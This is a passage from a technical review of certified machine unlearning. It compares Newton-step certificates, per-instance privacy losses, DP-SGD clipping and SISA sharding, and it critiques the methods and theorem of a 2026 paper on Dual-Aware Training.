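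Both papers compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the point and then received the same noise. Such a certificate does not guarantee accuracy, since with enough noise two models can be indistinguishable but useless. Benarroch and colleagues' guarantee also requires a smooth convex loss when training is deterministic, and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large parameters) when it is noisy. They name deep networks as an open problem.

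### As many parameters as points

Older theory assumed far more training points than parameters. Zou, Auddy and colleagues let the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of training points in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025). They assume a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and Gaussian inputs. They let the guarantee fail on a small share of datasets because the worst-case error over all datasets can be infinite.

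They conclude that two Newton steps are enough but one is not, even for deleting one point, because the noise needed after one step is too large. To hide an error of length $r$ in $p$ parameters, their Laplace noise vector needs a length of about $pr/\varepsilon$, and it changes a prediction by about that length divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training points. After one step, $r$ is around $1/\sqrt n$, so with $p\approx n$ the change in a prediction is around $1/\varepsilon$ and does not shrink as the dataset grows. A second step reduces $r$ to about $1/n$ or less, and the change then does shrink.

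*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include three of the same researchers, reaches the opposite conclusion about one step by changing the certificate. The new certificate requires only that telling an unlearned model from a retrained one is at least as hard as telling apart two overlapping bell curves, the comparison that f-INE uses. Gaussian noise then suffices, and its length is only about $\sqrt p\,r/\varepsilon$.

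| Method, with $p\approx n$ | Remaining error $r$ | Noise length | Change in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace noise | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Two steps, Laplace noise | $1/n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ |
| One step, Gaussian noise | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. The number of steps depends on the definition of the guarantee as well as on the accuracy of the Newton step. Both guarantees set the noise for the worst forget set of a given size in the dataset. But leverage hardly varies among Gaussian inputs, so we can learn little from the theory about data with real outliers.

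### Privacy losses in deep networks

A guarantee for a non-convex network is possible if training itself is noisy. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, study noisy gradient descent on a smooth loss with bounded gradients, followed by noisy fine-tuning on the retain set. They give each training point $z$ a *privacy loss* $P(z)$, which they calculate from the size of its gradients during training. It is an upper bound on how much the distribution of trained models changes when the point is left out. To bring the unlearned distribution within a distance $\tau$ of the retrained one, it is enough to fine-tune for

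$$k\ge A\,\ln\frac{B\,P(z)+C\,e_1}{\tau-e_2}$$

steps, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ measure how far training was from settling into its long-run distribution. Because of the logarithm, a point with ten times the privacy loss needs at most a fixed number of extra steps. But if $\tau$ is smaller than $e_2$, the theorem gives no guarantee however long the fine-tuning lasts.

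The researchers tested the ranking on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They sorted the images by privacy loss, took five forget sets of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking, and counted the passes of fine-tuning needed to bring each measure of forgetting within 5% of a retrained model's. Sets with higher privacy losses took longer, even in ordinary training without added noise. The hardest sets by privacy loss also took longer than the hardest sets by average confidence, which RUM can use in place of memorization scores.

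The experiments support using privacy losses for ranking, but they don't certify these deletions. The theorem covers one point at a time, and the existing bounds for groups were too loose to distinguish easy forget sets from hard ones. For ordinary training, the researchers had to assume a small amount of noise they had not added.

### Clipping every gradient

*Differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) limits each example's influence during training. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. With a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1. This provides *differential privacy*, which means that adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. An operator can then meet the certified-removal guarantee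 for one point without changing the model.

In the five-point regression, clipping every gradient (a point's input times its residual) at 0.8, without adding noise, gives a final slope of 1.2 instead of 1.8. Deleting the far point then lowers the slope by 0.2 instead of 0.8, which is three times the effect of deleting an ordinary point, compared with nineteen times without clipping. But clipping also raises the model's error on the far point from 0.8 to 3.2. If that point belongs to a rare group that will appear again, clipping has made the model worse for that group, as Feldman's theory predicts.

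The noise lowers accuracy further, and the budget has to cover every future deletion. To support ten deletions from a house-number classifier, Guo and colleagues trained it with a tenth of the total $\varepsilon$. At a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, the fully private network was 22.7% accurate. Accuracy was 71.2% when they used private training only for the network's features and certified removal for the last layer.

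Clipping also prevents an operator from giving typical points less noise because, as Benarroch and colleagues point out, it gives every example the same upper limit on its influence and so hides the differences between them. Some of the deleted person's influence also remains. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine Unlearning* that forgetting requires a contribution of zero, while a private model must keep a small contribution from each point to learn at all.

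### Keeping each point in one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues instead limit which parameters a point can affect. Their exact unlearning method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), trains a separate model on each shard of the data and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. To delete a point, the operator restores the parameters saved just before that point's slice and retrains from there.

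No step uses an influence estimate, so the instability of such estimates doesn't matter, and a memorized point takes no longer to delete than a typical one in the same slice. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that the method doesn't require a strongly convex loss. The deletion is exact only if people choose their requests without looking at the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends guarantees to requests that depend on earlier models by choosing the shards independently.

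With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for eight unlearning requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on a dataset of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two points on both. On ImageNet, SISA was 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop in accuracy on such tasks to about two points.

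Smaller shards give each model less training data, which probably reduces accuracy most on rare examples. If a training photograph is the only one of its kind, only one of the 20 models trains on it, and the other 19 can outvote that model on similar test images. The photograph may influence its shard's model more than it would influence a model trained on the full dataset, but its effect on the final vote is small.

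### Dual-Aware Training

Clipping and sharding limit every point, whether or not it would have been influential. Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, propose making the points' influence more equal during training. They measure how hard a point is to remove by the length of its influence function,

$$u_i=\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)\|,$$

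and divide each value by the average to get $\hat u_i$. Dual-Aware Training (DAT) then minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat u]+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{learn}},P_{\text{forget}}).$$

The second term penalises uneven influence. The third compares two distributions over the training points, one based on how readily the model learns each point and the other on how hard each point is to remove. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when they are the same.

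Pan and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. Fisher-Forget and Influence-Bal are unlearning methods for already trained models.

| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Variance of $\hat u$, relative | Seconds to unlearn | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 3.84 | – |
| Fisher-Forget | 93.0% | 0.24 | 0.82 | 2.30 | 3.5% |
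| Influence-Bal | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 2.05 | 9.1% |
| SISA | 92.8% | 0.18 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 45.0% |
| DAT | 93.0% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 7.6% |
| Retraining | 93.1% | 0 | – | 12.7 | – |

DAT appears to halve the variance and make unlearning 3.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy, but several of the numbers are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues describe 200 passes through the training data on a laptop. If retraining also took 200 passes, finishing in 12.7 seconds would mean processing more than 700,000 images a second, which is very unlikely. The divergence of exactly 0 for retraining is also odd, because retraining is ordinary training on fewer points and should give a value near 0.31. The table does not compare the models' predictions on the deleted images with a retrained model's, so it can't show how well any method removed those images' influence.

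#### The missing Hessian

The penalty needs $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ for every point, for which Pan and colleagues give the approximation

$$H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_jv_j^\top\nabla\ell_i,$$

where each $v_j$ is a random vector of independent standard normal entries. The Hessian doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The average of $v_jv_j^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the formula estimates the plain gradient. Hutch++, the method they cite for it, estimates the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is a different problem.

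The estimate is also very noisy because it uses four random vectors. In a network with a million parameters, the result would typically be about 500 times as long as the gradient and point in a mostly random direction. Dividing by the average removes the common scale but not the noise. If the code follows the printed formula, DAT makes gradient sizes more equal and ignores curvature, and the reported variance may not measure uneven influence.

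#### What the theorem proves

Pan and colleagues' main theorem states that the variance of $\hat u$ shrinks exponentially during training, down to a small floor:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat u]_T\le(1-\eta\mu)^T\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat u]_0+\frac{\eta\lambda_1\sigma_g^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ bounds the noise in the estimates. It assumes that the training loss is strongly convex near the solution, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction. An overparameterised network with flat valleys doesn't satisfy this.

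The bound fails even where the assumption holds. The proof discards the term that would let the penalty reduce the variance. As a result, $\lambda_1$ appears only in the floor, and a stronger penalty makes the bound worse. With both penalties set to zero, the bound implies that ordinary training makes all points equally influential. The five-point regression is strongly convex, but at its final slope of 1.8, $\hat u$ is 2.5 for the far point and 0.625 for each of the others. The variance is 0.56, and further training does not change it.

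Lower variance would not guarantee easier removal either. DAT divides by the average, so doubling every point's influence leaves the penalty unchanged. Clipping provides the limit on the largest absolute effect that a certificate needs, but this penalty does not.

#### Are easily learned points hard to forget?

Across 60 runs, the rank correlation between how readily the model learned a point and how long the point took to unlearn was weak and inconsistent, at about 0.2 or less in magnitude. This suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, whereas the paper's main claim is that the points a model learns most easily are often the hardest to delete.

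Another of the paper's results conflicts with its headline claim. Pan and colleagues measured how strongly each CIFAR-10 image contributed to the sharpest directions of curvature. This contribution had a correlation of −0.42 with how readily the model learned the image and +0.57 with their score $\varphi$, which they interpret here as difficulty of forgetting. Images with high curvature were therefore both hard to learn and hard to forget. But the paper first defines $\varphi$ as high for points that are easy to forget, and under that definition these images would be hard to learn but easy to forget, as the headline claims. The paper also finds that $u_i$ grows with curvature, which supports interpreting $\varphi$ as difficulty of forgetting. Two other studies support this too. Oddly shaped digits used the most removal budget in Guo and colleagues' work, and high-loss images took longest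 to unlearn in the experiments by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues.

A proper test of DAT would use a network small enough that its inverse Hessian can be computed exactly. Researchers could train it in three ways: normally, with a penalty on uneven influence, and with a penalty on uneven gradient sizes as a control. They should choose forget points that cover the full range of memorization scores, and do so before seeing the results. They would then run the same unlearning method for the same time on each network and compare its predictions on every deleted point with those of several models retrained in the same way, including any penalty. The results would support DAT's premise if the influence penalty brought the predictions closer to those of the retrained models than the control did, without lowering accuracy on rare classes. To test the headline claim, researchers would record when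 the normally trained network first learned each point and how long the point took to unlearn, and compare only points with similar memorization scores.
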